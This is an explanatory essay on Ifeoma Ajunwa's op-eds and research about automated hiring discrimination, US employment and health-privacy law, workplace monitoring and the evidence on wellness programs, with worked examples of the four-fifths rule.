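# Ifeoma Ajunwa's public writing on automated hiring and workplace surveillance

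## What Ajunwa has written for the public, and the law it assumes

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a Nigerian-American law professor and sociologist who studies what employers do with data about workers and job applicants. She holds the Asa Griggs Candler chair at Emory University School of Law in Atlanta and founded its AI and Future of Work Program. Since 2015 she has also written on these subjects for newspapers and magazines, arguing that employers collect too much data on their employees and that automated hiring systems can hide unlawful discrimination. These systems are software that advertises jobs, takes applications, or screens, ranks or interviews applicants with little or no human judgment.

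Ajunwa came to study hiring software indirectly. *Ifeoma Ajunwa C.V.* (Ajunwa, 2021) lists a law degree from the University of San Francisco, about two years of business and intellectual property practice there, and a Columbia doctorate in sociology with a dissertation on an organization for people leaving prison. In a 2023 interview with Tech Policy Press, *Ifeoma Ajunwa on The Quantified Worker*, she recalled that talking to formerly incarcerated people had alerted her to the spread of automated hiring. She taught at Cornell from 2017 and at the University of North Carolina from 2021, then moved to Emory in fall 2023, as Emory Law (2022) had announced.

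The National Science Foundation gave Ajunwa $526,877 for research on the design and ethics of hiring algorithms, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation gave $414,944 for a project on genetic wellness programs, with Forrest Briscoe as co-investigator. Microsoft gave an unrestricted $690,000 to the AI research program she directed at North Carolina. The gift is relevant because she criticizes workplace technology, though most of her op-eds on the subject predate it. She testified before a House committee in February 2020 and before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, in January 2023. Her book *The Quantified Worker* came out a few months later. The title is her term for a worker whose body, mind and conduct an employer reduces to data for its own use.

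### The public pieces, 2015 to 2023

Ajunwa's CV lists op-eds and research separately, so readers can usually match an op-ed to the paper it is based on only by subject and date. The exception is *The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons*, an essay for the blog of the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, a network of legal scholars. In it, Ajunwa says the essay is based on her article "The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention".

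| Date | Outlet and title | Subject | Closest research |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 13, 2015 | Huffington Post, "Do You Know Where Your Health Data Is?" | Control of personal health data | "Genetic Testing Meets Big Data" (2014) |
| March 4, 2015 | The New York Times, "There's No Guarantee of Anonymity" | Anonymity in online genetic databases | "Genetic Testing Meets Big Data" (2014); "Genetic Data and Civil Rights" (2016) |
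| January 2017 | Harvard Business Review, "Workplace Wellness Programs Could Be Putting Your Health Data at Risk" | Health data in wellness programs | "Health and Big Data", with Kate Crawford and Joel Ford (2016) |
| May 19, 2017 | The Atlantic, "Corporate Surveillance Is Turning Human Workers Into Fungible Cogs" | Monitoring of employees | "Limitless Worker Surveillance", with Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz (2017) |
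| April 2018 | American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), "The Rise of Platform Authoritarianism" | Job ads and hiring platforms | "Age Discrimination by Platforms" (2019) |
| October 8, 2019 | The New York Times, "Beware of Automated Hiring" | Discrimination by hiring platforms | "The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention" (2020; a draft was online by April 2019) |
| October 5, 2020 | LPE Project, "The Algorithmic Capture of Employment and the Tertius Bifrons" | Algorithms as gatekeepers to jobs | "The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention" (2020) |
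| May 2023 | WIRED, "Unfair Automated Hiring Systems Are Everywhere" | Discrimination and vendors' marketing claims | "The Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring" (2021); *The Quantified Worker* (2023) |

The Harvard Business Review appears to have published only one article by Ajunwa. Her CV and her Emory Law faculty profile, *Ifeoma Ajunwa*, each list the same single title and differ only on the day (January 7 in the CV, January 19 in the profile).

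The accounts given here of Ajunwa's two best-known pieces on hiring are second-hand. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research center on internet and society where she is a faculty associate, quotes her 2019 New York Times op-ed as calling for "new laws and mandates". In its notice of her WIRED piece, the center quotes her as wanting the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to regulate what vendors claim for their products. Her views on wellness programs also come second-hand, from *What's the Matter with Workplace Wellness*, a post on the labor law blog OnLabor, which quotes her as calling the programs a kind of "participatory surveillance". Her ACLU essay, *The Rise of Platform Authoritarianism*, is available in full. In it, Ajunwa (2018) uses "platform authoritarianism" for the position of job seekers who must accept a platform's terms without knowing what happens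 to their data or whether the terms are lawful.

The Berkman Klein Center's dated list of Ajunwa's work and appearances, which runs to October 30, 2026, contains no newspaper or magazine op-ed from 2024, 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence that she wrote none, because the list also omits her Harvard Business Review and Atlantic articles. The entries from those years are mostly writing for professional readers, including an essay on worker data in the Yale Law Journal Forum, described in Berkman Klein Center's *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), and a 2026 Georgetown Law Journal article that proposes a federal AI commission. The closest thing to an op-ed is a perspective in the New England Journal of Medicine, written with two coauthors. According to Berkman Klein Center's *Medical AI and Clinician Surveillance* (2025), the three warn clinicians that software reading their messages to patients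 could also track their tone and diagnostic reasoning.

Her case to general readers therefore rests on pieces from 2023 and earlier, when public discussion of AI was mostly about other subjects. In a radio interview carried by Connecticut Public (2023), she complained that the conversation had been "hijacked a bit by AI doomsday scenarios" while employers were already using AI to quantify workers.

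### Kinds of hiring software

The oldest and simplest tool is the keyword filter, which drops every résumé that lacks the terms or minimum qualifications an employer lists. A résumé scorer, which a vendor trains on records of past applicants or employees, ranks new résumés by how closely they resemble those of people who did well. Nobody writes down the rule it uses, and often nobody can state it. Ad-targeting tools operate earlier, determining who sees the vacancy.

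Manshel's law review article on AI recruitment, *The Bigotry of the Future*, groups tests such as games and personality assessments with résumé screeners and video interviews as the main types of hiring tool now spreading. In a scored video interview, the applicant records answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and software scores the recording. Some products once scored facial movements as well as words. HireVue, the best-known vendor, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 use its algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). In newer products, a language model conducts the first interview by text or voice.

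If a filter rejected an applicant, a lawyer who obtains its settings can point to the offending line. A learned score may have no such line, and the lawyer then has to argue from who got through and who did not. US law has a separate theory for each situation.

### Discrimination law

In the ACLU essay, Ajunwa cites the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Civil Rights Act without explaining either. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, prohibits employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also applies to employment agencies and unions.

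Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination against a person because of a protected trait. An employer commits it by setting software to reject women, or to reject graduates of women's colleges in order to exclude women. In the second case the college is a proxy variable, a neutral-looking fact that tracks the trait. Intent is hard to prove because few employers admit a motive, so an applicant usually starts by showing that she was qualified, that the employer turned her down, and that it kept looking for someone else. The employer then has to offer a lawful reason, and the applicant has to persuade the court that the reason is a pretext. The burden of persuasion stays with her throughout. One of Ajunwa's proposals, a claim she calls discrimination per se, would address this by making the employer disprove bias once an applicant had pointed to a plainly suspect feature of the system.

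Disparate impact is unlawful harm to a protected group, whatever the employer's motive, from a neutral-looking practice that the job does not justify. The Supreme Court recognized the theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), where a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements kept out Black workers at a much higher rate than white workers, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to performing the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must identify a particular practice and show its effect. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused a workable alternative with a smaller effect. Courts can order back pay and changes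 in practice, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

*In Search of A Simple Test for Job Discrimination*, by the employment law scholar Pandya (2026), describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. They generally don't treat a smaller gap as evidence.

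Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and a résumé filter passes 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 42/60, or 0.70, which counts as evidence of adverse impact because it is below 0.80. If 48 women had passed, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80, and the rule would not have flagged the filter. The ratio doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law in either case, because the employer may still be able to justify the filter.

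The rule ignores the number of applicants, and Pandya notes that many critics think it less accurate than more complex statistical tests. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass a filter, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.67 and the filter fails the rule, although a gap of two people could easily be luck. If 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.83 and the filter satisfies the rule, although a gap of 1,000 people is very unlikely to be luck. Automated hiring systems tend to operate at the larger scale, where the simple ratio is most likely to miss a real disparity. The agencies' guidelines let investigators count a smaller gap when it is statistically and practically significant.

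The result also depends on which applicants are counted together. Suppose the employer has a second job opening with the figures reversed, so that 42 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women pass. Each job on its own fails the four-fifths rule, one against women and the other against men. When the two are pooled, 102 of 200 men and 102 of 200 women pass, a ratio of 1. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling had hidden disparities of this kind in real data. They studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor's algorithms, and examined each position separately, as Title VII requires. Of the applications from Black applicants, 25.87% went to positions where the outcomes showed adverse impact against them. Earlier work that pooled a vendor's data had found very little adverse impact.

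The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects people aged 40 and over and applies to employers with 20 or more employees. It also bans job advertisements that state an age preference. The ACLU essay opens with an example from a ProPublica investigation, a job ad aimed only at Facebook users aged 27 to 40. An explicit age range points to disparate treatment. Without proof of motive, a challenge to a filter on graduation year would have to proceed as a disparate impact claim, and the age law is weaker than Title VII on such claims. The Supreme Court allowed them in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but an employer can defeat them by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts held, in 2016 and 2019, that only existing employees can bring these claims, not applicants. Some trial courts elsewhere have let applicants sue. Ajunwa's hiring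 pieces are about applicants, whose protection under the age law therefore depends partly on where they live.

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 limits platforms' liability for content that third parties post, and Facebook argued in court filings that the law protected it from claims over discriminatory ads.

In April 2025, after the last of the op-eds, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, objects to the change in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that the doctrine is one of the few existing tools for holding automated employment systems to account, because it tests whether a screen measures what the job requires. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so rejected applicants can still sue under it themselves. But they now have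 less reason to expect a federal agency to investigate for them, and an individual applicant rarely has the selection figures that a disparate impact claim needs.

### Health privacy and genetic information

The wellness and surveillance pieces rest on different statutes. The wellness pieces rest on the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which readers often think covers more than it does. Its privacy rule binds health plans, most health care providers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors who handle data for any of these. It does not bind an employer acting as an employer or cover the health details in an ordinary personnel file.

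Workplace wellness programs reward employees for health checks, exercise or tracking. HIPAA protects the data participants hand over if the program is part of the employer's group health plan, but not if the employer offers the same program directly, though other laws may apply. Few employees ever see the paperwork that determines which kind of program they are in. HIPAA also generally doesn't cover data from a step counter that an employee buys and links to a commercial app. A person whose data leaks can't sue under HIPAA and can only complain to the government.

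The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) has a narrower subject and stricter prohibitions. It bars health insurers from using genetic information to set eligibility or premiums, and bars employers with 15 or more employees from using it in hiring, firing, pay or promotion. With some exceptions, these employers may not request it either. Genetic information includes family medical history, so asking employees on a questionnaire whether their mothers had breast cancer counts as a request for it. An illness the employee already has falls under the Americans with Disabilities Act instead.

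One of the exceptions covers voluntary wellness programs. An employer may collect genetic information through such a program if the employee agrees in writing and the employer itself sees only aggregate results, but it may not pay employees for the information. GINA also excludes disparate impact claims, so an employee who suspects that a neutral-looking health score disadvantages people with a particular inherited risk would have to prove that the employer intended that effect.

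## How automated hiring can shut out applicants

Ajunwa argues that automated hiring can turn people away at several points before anyone at the company has considered them, and that most of them will never learn why. They may not see the ad, be unable to submit the form, or be screened out by résumé software or a scored interview. In her New York Times op-ed, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, she asked how to ensure that hiring platforms "do not worsen employment discrimination" and answered that nobody should rely on them without adequate safeguards. She gives her examples in the ACLU essay, in two law review articles and in her 2023 testimony to the EEOC.

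### Job ads

The age-limited Facebook ad that opens the ACLU essay was for a social media director at the software company HubSpot. Mark Edelstein, an unemployed 58-year-old social media strategist, logged in to Facebook in December 2017 and did not see it. Facebook showed him ads for marketing software and a travel site instead. Ajunwa concludes that Edelstein "never had a chance at the job". The facts she gives don't quite support that, because she doesn't say whether HubSpot also advertised the job elsewhere, where he could have found it. He did lose the chance to hear of it as younger users did, and he had no way of knowing that he had missed the ad.

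Ajunwa (2020), in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*, contrasts job ads on Facebook with those in print. Every reader of a newspaper can see its job ads, but Facebook can sort users by sex and show an ad only to men, and the discrimination may go unnoticed for some time. She also describes a subtler tool, Lookalike Audiences. An employer gave Facebook a list of its current workers, and Facebook showed the job ad to users who resembled them demographically, without anyone having to choose an age or a race. Lawyers in a class action argued that the law should treat this like word-of-mouth hiring, which courts have long been suspicious of because it tends to reproduce the existing workforce.

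In March 2019, less than a year after the ACLU essay, Facebook settled with the ACLU, the Communications Workers of America and others. It agreed to stop advertisers from targeting job ads by age, gender, race or zip code, and to stop using age, gender and zip code to build lookalike audiences for those ads. The settlement addressed the practice that kept the HubSpot ad from Edelstein. Facebook agreed only to study whether its own models might still skew who saw an ad.

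### Forms that block an application

*An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) begins with two people who cannot finish an online application. A mother wants a sales job at a shop that is open from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. She enters her availability as 9 to 3 on weekdays, while her children are at school, and the form returns an error. She restarts her computer, gets the same error and gives up. A man of 53 applies for a job that requires a degree and finds that the menu of graduation years goes back only to 2000.

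Ajunwa writes that both stories reflect real experiences, and she gives their sources in footnotes. The graduation menu comes from a 2017 post on a blog about age discrimination. The mother's story appears to dramatize what happened when Ajunwa and her coauthor, the information scholar Daniel Greene, tried to apply for a part-time job at what she describes only as a major retail employer. They could not submit the form unless they declared unlimited availability.

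In *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, Ajunwa told the EEOC about an attempt to apply to one retailer, which she called a field experiment. The term usually means a study that varies something, such as the name on a résumé, and compares the results. Her example shows that such a form existed, and since women do more caregiving than men, it is reasonable to infer that the form would deter more women. It doesn't show how many employers use one. For Upturn's *Essential Work*, researchers at the nonprofit, which studies technology and civil rights, applied for entry-level jobs at 15 large employers of hourly workers in 2020 and 2021 and recorded each step. But they sent each employer only one application, under an author's real name, so they could document what the forms required but not how different groups fared.

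Ajunwa's legal argument depends heavily on the further claim that these systems keep no record of the people they block. In the 2021 article she wrote that a system "may not retain any record" of the failed attempts. In her later testimony she made the claim about most automated hiring systems. Both times she cites Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* without a page number. The claim is plausible, but web software often logs abandoned forms for other purposes, so someone would have to check each system.

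If Ajunwa is right about a system, the employer's records can hide evidence that matters in a disparate impact case. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an application, and a question about availability prevents 10 men and 30 women from finishing. The employer then passes 54 of the remaining 90 men and 42 of the remaining 70 women. The pass rate in its records, which cover only finished applications, is 60% for both sexes. Among everyone who started, the rates are 54% for men and 42% for women, a ratio of 0.78, which would fail the four-fifths rule.

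Both blocked applicants faced the take-it-or-leave-it terms that Ajunwa calls platform authoritarianism. She credits the idea to a Washington Post article she published about two weeks before the ACLU essay. *Platforms at Work* (Ajunwa and Greene, 2019), her study of hiring platforms with Greene, made it more concrete. An excerpt published by UMD iSchool (2019), Greene's department at the University of Maryland, describes applying for a job at a Target store. Applicants spent hours on a system built by Equifax, the credit reporting company, choosing from preset menus and taking personality and skills tests. They had 32 characters to describe each previous job.

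Online forms can enforce an employer's terms more strictly than paper forms did, which supports the word "authoritarianism" even though employers dictated the terms of job applications long before they had software. An applicant with a paper form could write "mornings only" in the margin, and whoever opened the envelope would see it. A required field on a web page removes that option. In the 2020 article, Ajunwa also calls the platform a "tertius bifrons", or two-faced third party. It appears to serve both applicant and employer, but only the employer can have it customized.

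### Screening by proxy variables

In the testimony, Ajunwa described a lawyer's audit of a hiring system trained, presumably, on the résumés of top performers. The two facts the system treated as most relevant were that an applicant was named Jared and had played lacrosse in high school. She explained that both are proxy variables, because Social Security records link the name closely to white men, and lacrosse is an expensive sport found mostly at well-funded schools in wealthy, largely white neighborhoods.

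The lawyer, Mark Girouard, told this story to the news site Quartz in 2018. His client decided not to use the tool, which Ajunwa mentioned in the 2020 article but not in the testimony. As she tells it, the story is evidence that a screener can learn such a rule, but not that the rule kept anyone from getting a job. It also suggests that an audit can catch the problem, which supports her later argument that audits should be compulsory.

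In 2020, she also used the Jared story to illustrate apophenia, the habit of seeing patterns in chance. She introduces the idea with an invented company that trains software on the résumés of ten star employees, all of them men who happen to list rock climbing as a hobby. The software concludes that good workers are male climbers. More data would probably correct an error like that, but it would not correct a true proxy, because a company that has mostly hired and promoted white men will have more records of successful white men the further back it looks. Ajunwa's accounts don't establish whether the Jared result was a chance pattern or a true proxy.

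Amazon's abandoned recruiting system gives a clearer example of a proxy. According to the press reports Ajunwa cites, engineers in Edinburgh built 500 models that searched past candidates' résumés for about 50,000 terms. Most of those résumés came from men. The system marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and filtered out graduates of two women's colleges.

Ajunwa also gives the example of a named applicant, Kyle Behm, whose story she takes from O'Neil. Behm was a college student with a near-perfect SAT score and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Supermarkets and shops that used a personality test turned him down repeatedly for minimum-wage jobs. His case concerns disability law, and it suggests how one kind of test can shut a person out of many jobs when many employers use it.

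Most of these examples would be familiar from newspaper stories about biased algorithms, but the 2020 article's explanation of them is distinctive. Ajunwa argues that bias in hiring software is mainly a legal problem, because American courts defer to employers and let them select for something as vague as "cultural fit". The software turns that vague preference into fixed variables. An employer could even use data this way to disguise intentional discrimination, a practice she calls data-laundering.

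The main court case Ajunwa cites on cultural fit involves no software. A Utah school district declined to renew the contract of a Native American teacher, the only one of its 47 new provisional teachers it let go. Her principal had told her she was "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place" at the school. The teacher still lost, in 2005, because she could not show that the superintendent, who made the final decision, shared the principal's motive. The argument about cultural fit is missing from the ACLU essay and gets about two sentences in the testimony. It deserves more space because it explains why Ajunwa doubts that better engineering will solve the problem.

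### Scored video interviews

Ajunwa objects most strongly to software that scores recorded interviews. She told the EEOC that the practice resembles phrenology, the discredited attempt to read character from the shape of the skull, and that the government should ban it. In the 2021 article, she found no scientific studies showing that facial expressions cause success at work. She adds that developers have often trained these systems on white men's faces and voices, so the software may misread women and people of other races. Speech scoring may also penalize an accent.

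HireVue, the main target of Ajunwa's criticism of facial analysis, had dropped the practice well before she testified. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) attributes the decision partly to criticism, including a 2019 complaint to the Federal Trade Commission by the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center. Ajunwa knew of the change, but the trade publication HR Brew quotes her law review article on video interviews as arguing that HireVue's combination of AI and video had "become entrenched as standard practice for recruitment". Her point about accents does not depend on facial analysis, and in her testimony she cites an audit suggesting that HireVue's scores might already have a problem with accents.

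Ajunwa's figures for the spread of automated video interviews are wrong. She told the commissioners that 60% of organizations used video interviews in 2018 and that the use of automated video interviews rose to 86% in 2020. The second figure comes from a poll of 334 human resources leaders that the research firm Gartner (2020) conducted on April 13, 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic. It found that 86% of their organizations were using new virtual technology to interview candidates, which would include a manager talking to an applicant over Zoom. The poll therefore didn't measure how many employers let software score the recording, and the rise from 60% to 86% mostly reflects offices closing.

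Ajunwa's 2021 article contains a similar confusion. It lists companies that offer "automated video interviewing," but she describes some of them mainly as recording interviews for recruiters to watch.

### How past hires shape later ones

In the 2020 article, Ajunwa describes automated hiring as a closed loop. Algorithms determine who sees the ad, and therefore who applies. Software sorts the résumés, and more software evaluates the people hired. The employer then uses those evaluations to decide whom the next ad should reach and what the next screen should look for.

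Suppose a sales team is 80% male, and an ad tool shows the next vacancy to 1,000 people in the same proportion, all of whom apply. If the screener treats both sexes alike, the new hires will also be about 80% male, so the ads preserve the imbalance without adding to it. Now suppose the screener passes 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The group that passes has 400 men and 80 women, so it is 83% male. If the employer models the next ad audience on that group, the next group to pass will be about 86% male. The women's pass rate is exactly four-fifths of the men's each time, so the rule of thumb never flags the screener.

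Ajunwa says the loop forms if nobody intervenes. She supports this with examples of separate stages, such as Goldman Sachs scanning résumés for signs of success at the firm, rather than data from one employer over several rounds of hiring. Data is still needed to show whether real loops amplify bias this way, and how fast.

Ajunwa has historical evidence that vendors encouraged employers to hire people like their existing staff. For *Platforms at Work*, she and Greene collected 135 texts from the trade press, popular press and corporate archives, covering 1990 to 2006. They read the texts to see what vendors promised, and examined what the platforms let managers do. This is a sound way to learn how companies sold the software, but it cannot show whom employers hired.

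In the testimony, Ajunwa reported the finding more broadly than she had before, saying that vendors first advertised hiring platforms with the slogan "clone your best worker". In the 2020 article, the wording is "clone your best people" and comes from instruction manuals by one vendor, Unicru. She also acknowledged in the article that vendors advertised the platforms as a way to reduce bias, and a buyer could easily have believed both messages.

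### How common the software is

The ACLU essay cites an unnamed "recent study" for the claim that nearly all Global 500 companies had replaced paper applications with platforms that screen and sort. In the 2020 article, Ajunwa attributes a very similar claim to a 2006 report by Linda Barber of the Institute for Employment Studies, a British research center. In the 2021 article, she cites the same report for the statement that nearly all *Fortune* 500 companies "now" use algorithmic recruitment and hiring tools. The Fortune 500 ranks American companies, not the largest in the world as the Global 500 does. A 2006 report also cannot show what companies on either list were doing in 2021.

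Her other evidence is an informal survey she did with Greene of the top twenty private employers in the Fortune 500, most of them retailers. In 2021 she wrote that these companies hired almost exclusively through online platforms, but in the testimony she said that all of them used automated hiring systems. The first statement doesn't establish the second, because an online form may only collect answers, although in the 2020 article she does say that software sorted the applications first. The survey is also weak evidence about employers in general, since it covers only twenty very large companies, but those companies matter a good deal to people looking for low-wage work.

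The broad claim has probably since become true of large companies. In *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a 2026 summary of the study by Bommasani and colleagues, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, states that 90% of US employers use AI to sort and rank applicants, but it cites no source.

### Whether human recruiters are worse

People discriminate too, and software might do it less. Ajunwa reports the evidence for this fairly. In the 2021 article, she cites an analysis of 17 studies in which a simple equation beat human judgment of applicants by at least 25%, though that result concerns accuracy rather than fairness. She also cites a study of a screening algorithm that favored "nontraditional" candidates more than human screeners did and was less biased against groups underrepresented at the firm.

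Ajunwa argues that the question under antidiscrimination law is whether a hiring system unlawfully excludes protected groups, and that software needs oversight even when it improves on human decisions. She does not try to settle whether people or software are better at hiring. In the 2020 article, she adds that the choice between them is partly a false one, because people pick the training data and decide which variables count.

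This is a good legal answer. An employer sued over a screen has to show that the job justifies it, and cannot defend it by showing that its recruiters were more prejudiced. The answer is less useful as a guide to policy. If a regulator bans scored interviews, as Ajunwa asked the EEOC to do, somebody else has to assess those applicants, and it matters whether that person will be fairer. In the New York Times, as the Berkman Klein Center quotes her, Ajunwa asked how to stop platforms from *worsening* discrimination. Telling whether they worsen it requires comparing them with what they replaced.

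In 2020 Ajunwa called for long-term, properly controlled studies across several industries to settle the matter. The study by Bommasani and colleagues partly meets that need, covering 3.4 million people who applied for about 1,700 positions in 11 sectors. Besides the adverse impact on Black applicants, Stanford HAI reports that 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions where the tool's recommendations failed the four-fifths rule for their group. Had the tool recommended Black and Asian candidates at the same rate as the most favored group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

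These are large disparities in software that employers used, and they support Ajunwa's claim that the risk is real, but they don't answer the objection. The researchers write that such tools "increase racial bias", but their measures compare racial groups with each other, not the software with a recruiter reading the same applications. A language model that reads résumés or conducts interviews might also do better or worse than this one vendor's models.

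The 2026 results bear more directly on Ajunwa's argument about scale. She wrote in 2020 that a biased manager can harm only so many people, while an algorithm can sort thousands of résumés or hide an ad from millions. Put that way, the comparison is unfair, because the software replaces many managers, who could together do as much harm if they all shared a prejudice.

The better version of the argument is that managers disagree about applicants. Suppose each of four employers rejects half its applicants, independently of the others. Someone who applies to all four has a 1 in 16 chance of four rejections. If all four use the same score and cutoff, the chance is 1 in 2. Stanford HAI reports that the tool did shut the same people out wherever they applied. But the 3.4 million people in the data sent about 4 million applications, so at least 2.8 million of them applied only once and cannot have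 experienced this.

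## How wellness programs and monitoring collect data on workers

An applicant who gets the job gives her employer far more to measure. Ajunwa's best-known article on this subject appeared in the Harvard Business Review in January 2017 and dealt with workplace wellness programs. The fullest description of it is second-hand, a summary in the trade press: Becker's Hospital Review's *Are company wellness programs putting employees' information at risk?*

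### From the worker to the vendor

In Ajunwa's account, a worker joins a wellness program, often for a reward, and fills in a questionnaire or takes a medical exam. Many employers hire an outside vendor to run the program, so the vendor gets the results. Ajunwa argues that HIPAA doesn't protect these results because the vendor isn't a health care provider. The vendor may then sell the data, or hackers may steal it.

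Ajunwa's claim about a gap in HIPAA is too broad. HIPAA covers any vendor that works for an employer's group health plan. HHS's 2015 guidance, *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs*, gives lower premiums as an example of a reward in a wellness program offered through such a plan. The gap therefore exists for programs that employers offer directly, but HIPAA covers many of the programs with the most money at stake. An employer that helps run a covered program must also agree not to use the data in employment decisions.

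The evidence that vendors sell the data is thin. Ajunwa relies on a 2015 CNN article, which was probably CNN's version of a Kaiser Health News investigation, since SHRM's *Wellness Programs Raise Privacy Concerns* credits CNN with the same story about the city of Houston. If so, the article she cites may include her own comments. In the investigation, KFF Health News' *Workplace Wellness Programs Put Employee Privacy At Risk*, Ajunwa says of the vendors, "I would be surprised if they're not selling it, because it's valuable." Two vendors, Audax and Welltok, denied selling personal data. Audax's privacy officer said that no third party could market to members, but the reporters found that the company's fine print allowed it. They also wrote that nobody knew whether data brokers were getting wellness data.

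They had better evidence that people can be identified from data with the names removed, which vendors routinely share and HIPAA doesn't protect. Harvard researchers had used birthdays and zip codes to identify more than a fifth of the participants in a supposedly anonymous genetics survey.

### Consent when refusal costs money

Ajunwa tells employees to "carefully read the consent forms for health data collection" and to make sure they understand how the vendor and the employer will use the data. She tells employers to assess their legal liabilities, especially those from collecting big data. The advice to employers is more likely to have an effect, because the employer picks the vendor and negotiates the contract.

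In the fall of 2014, Houston required city employees to give its wellness vendor, Audax, their disease history, blood pressure, and drug and seat-belt use. The form let Audax pass this information to other vendors and warned that some of it might become publicly visible. Employees read the form and knew what they would be giving up, but anyone who refused had to pay an extra $300 a year for medical coverage. The city switched to another program only after the police union and other employees objected.

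The form also warned that the information might be "subject to re-disclosure" and lose the protection of privacy law. HIPAA requires a warning like this when people authorize the release of protected records, so the Houston data may have been protected until the employee signed the form. This problem differs from the one in the Harvard Business Review article, and an employee who can't afford the $300 can't solve it by reading the form carefully.

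Yale charged a higher fee, according to Shestack's OnLabor post on wellness programs: about 6,000 union employees had to take part in the university's program or pay $25 a week, or $1,300 a year. Employees sued, and in 2022 Yale agreed to settle for $1.29 million. That is about $215 for each employee covered, less than nine weeks of the fee.

The law is unclear about when such a charge makes a program compulsory. The Affordable Care Act lets employers offer rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of coverage ($2,400 on an $8,000 plan), or up to 50% for programs to stop smoking. The Americans with Disabilities Act and GINA still require that workers give medical information voluntarily. The EEOC tried to reconcile the statutes by adopting the 30% limit, but in *AARP v. EEOC* (2017) a federal judge found that the agency hadn't justified the number, and the limit lapsed in 2019. The Yale settlement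 didn't resolve the question. Neither does calling the money a reward, since a worker who forgoes a $1,300 discount loses as much as one who pays a $1,300 fee.

Ajunwa is blunter about consent in her research than in her advice to employees. In *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz (2017) call employee consent "essentially ceremonial", because a worker whose employer can fire her at will has no real room to negotiate. They posted a draft in March 2016, ten months before the Harvard Business Review piece.

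### Three proposed laws

The earlier research paper, *Health and Big Data* (2016), which Ajunwa wrote with Kate Crawford and Joel Ford, offers vendors an ethical framework for programs that cut health care costs without unduly burdening workers. In *Limitless Worker Surveillance*, Ajunwa and her coauthors turn from voluntary ethics to legislation. They start from the view that people should not have to trade their privacy for a job.

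They also worry about discrimination that existing law mostly allows. Wellness programs concentrate on weight and smoking, and in nine states at the time an employer could fire someone for smoking at home, so a smoker who signs up for help quitting is taking a risk. They claim, less convincingly, that an employer may look at the data on any fitness tracker it hands out because it owns the device. They support this with a sociologist's remark about company laptops, not a case or a statute. If the tracker belongs to a health plan's program, HIPAA restricts what the employer can see.

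Ajunwa and colleagues consider three laws. They like a general privacy law on the European model least, because it would rely on consent and employers could call almost any data "work-related". A single standard for every kind of data also tends to be low.

Ajunwa and her coauthors prefer an Employee Privacy Protection Act, which would limit monitoring to workplaces and work tasks. Employers could not track people off duty, and employees could not waive the protection, just as they cannot agree to work for less than the minimum wage. The narrowest proposal, an Employee Health Information Privacy Act, would protect health data from any program or device connected with a job. Employees who leave could ask to have their records destroyed.

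The health information act would close the HIPAA gap, since protection would no longer depend on how the employer set up the program. But it would let a vendor sell the data with the employee's permission. The authors argue that such permission means little, and an employer could require it for the discount. The act needs the ban on waivers from their broader proposal.

### Whether wellness programs work

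Employers can reply that the programs make people healthier and save money. In a 2010 review, the economists Katherine Baicker, David Cutler and Zirui Song estimated that each dollar spent on wellness saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absenteeism costs. Savings that large might justify some loss of privacy.

Estimates of this kind can be wrong if the employees who join a program already had lower medical costs than those who stay out. Suppose those who join already cost $400 a month and the others cost $600. A program that does nothing will appear to save $200 a month for each person who joins. Researchers can avoid this error by randomly choosing whom to offer the program.

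In *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, Reif, Chan and colleagues studied 4,834 employees of the University of Illinois, 3,300 of whom got incentives to take part in a wellness program. In the first year, health care for the employees in the program cost $566 a month, compared with $562 for the control group, according to NBER's *Assessing an Illinois Workplace Wellness Program*. After more than two years, the program had increased health screening, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity or how healthy people said they were. According to NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness*, the results rule out 84% of earlier estimates for spending and absenteeism. Song and Baicker ran a trial of a wellness program at a warehouse retail chain and reported in 2019 that the program had not reduced medical spending after 18 months, which contradicts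 an earlier, hopeful review they had helped write.

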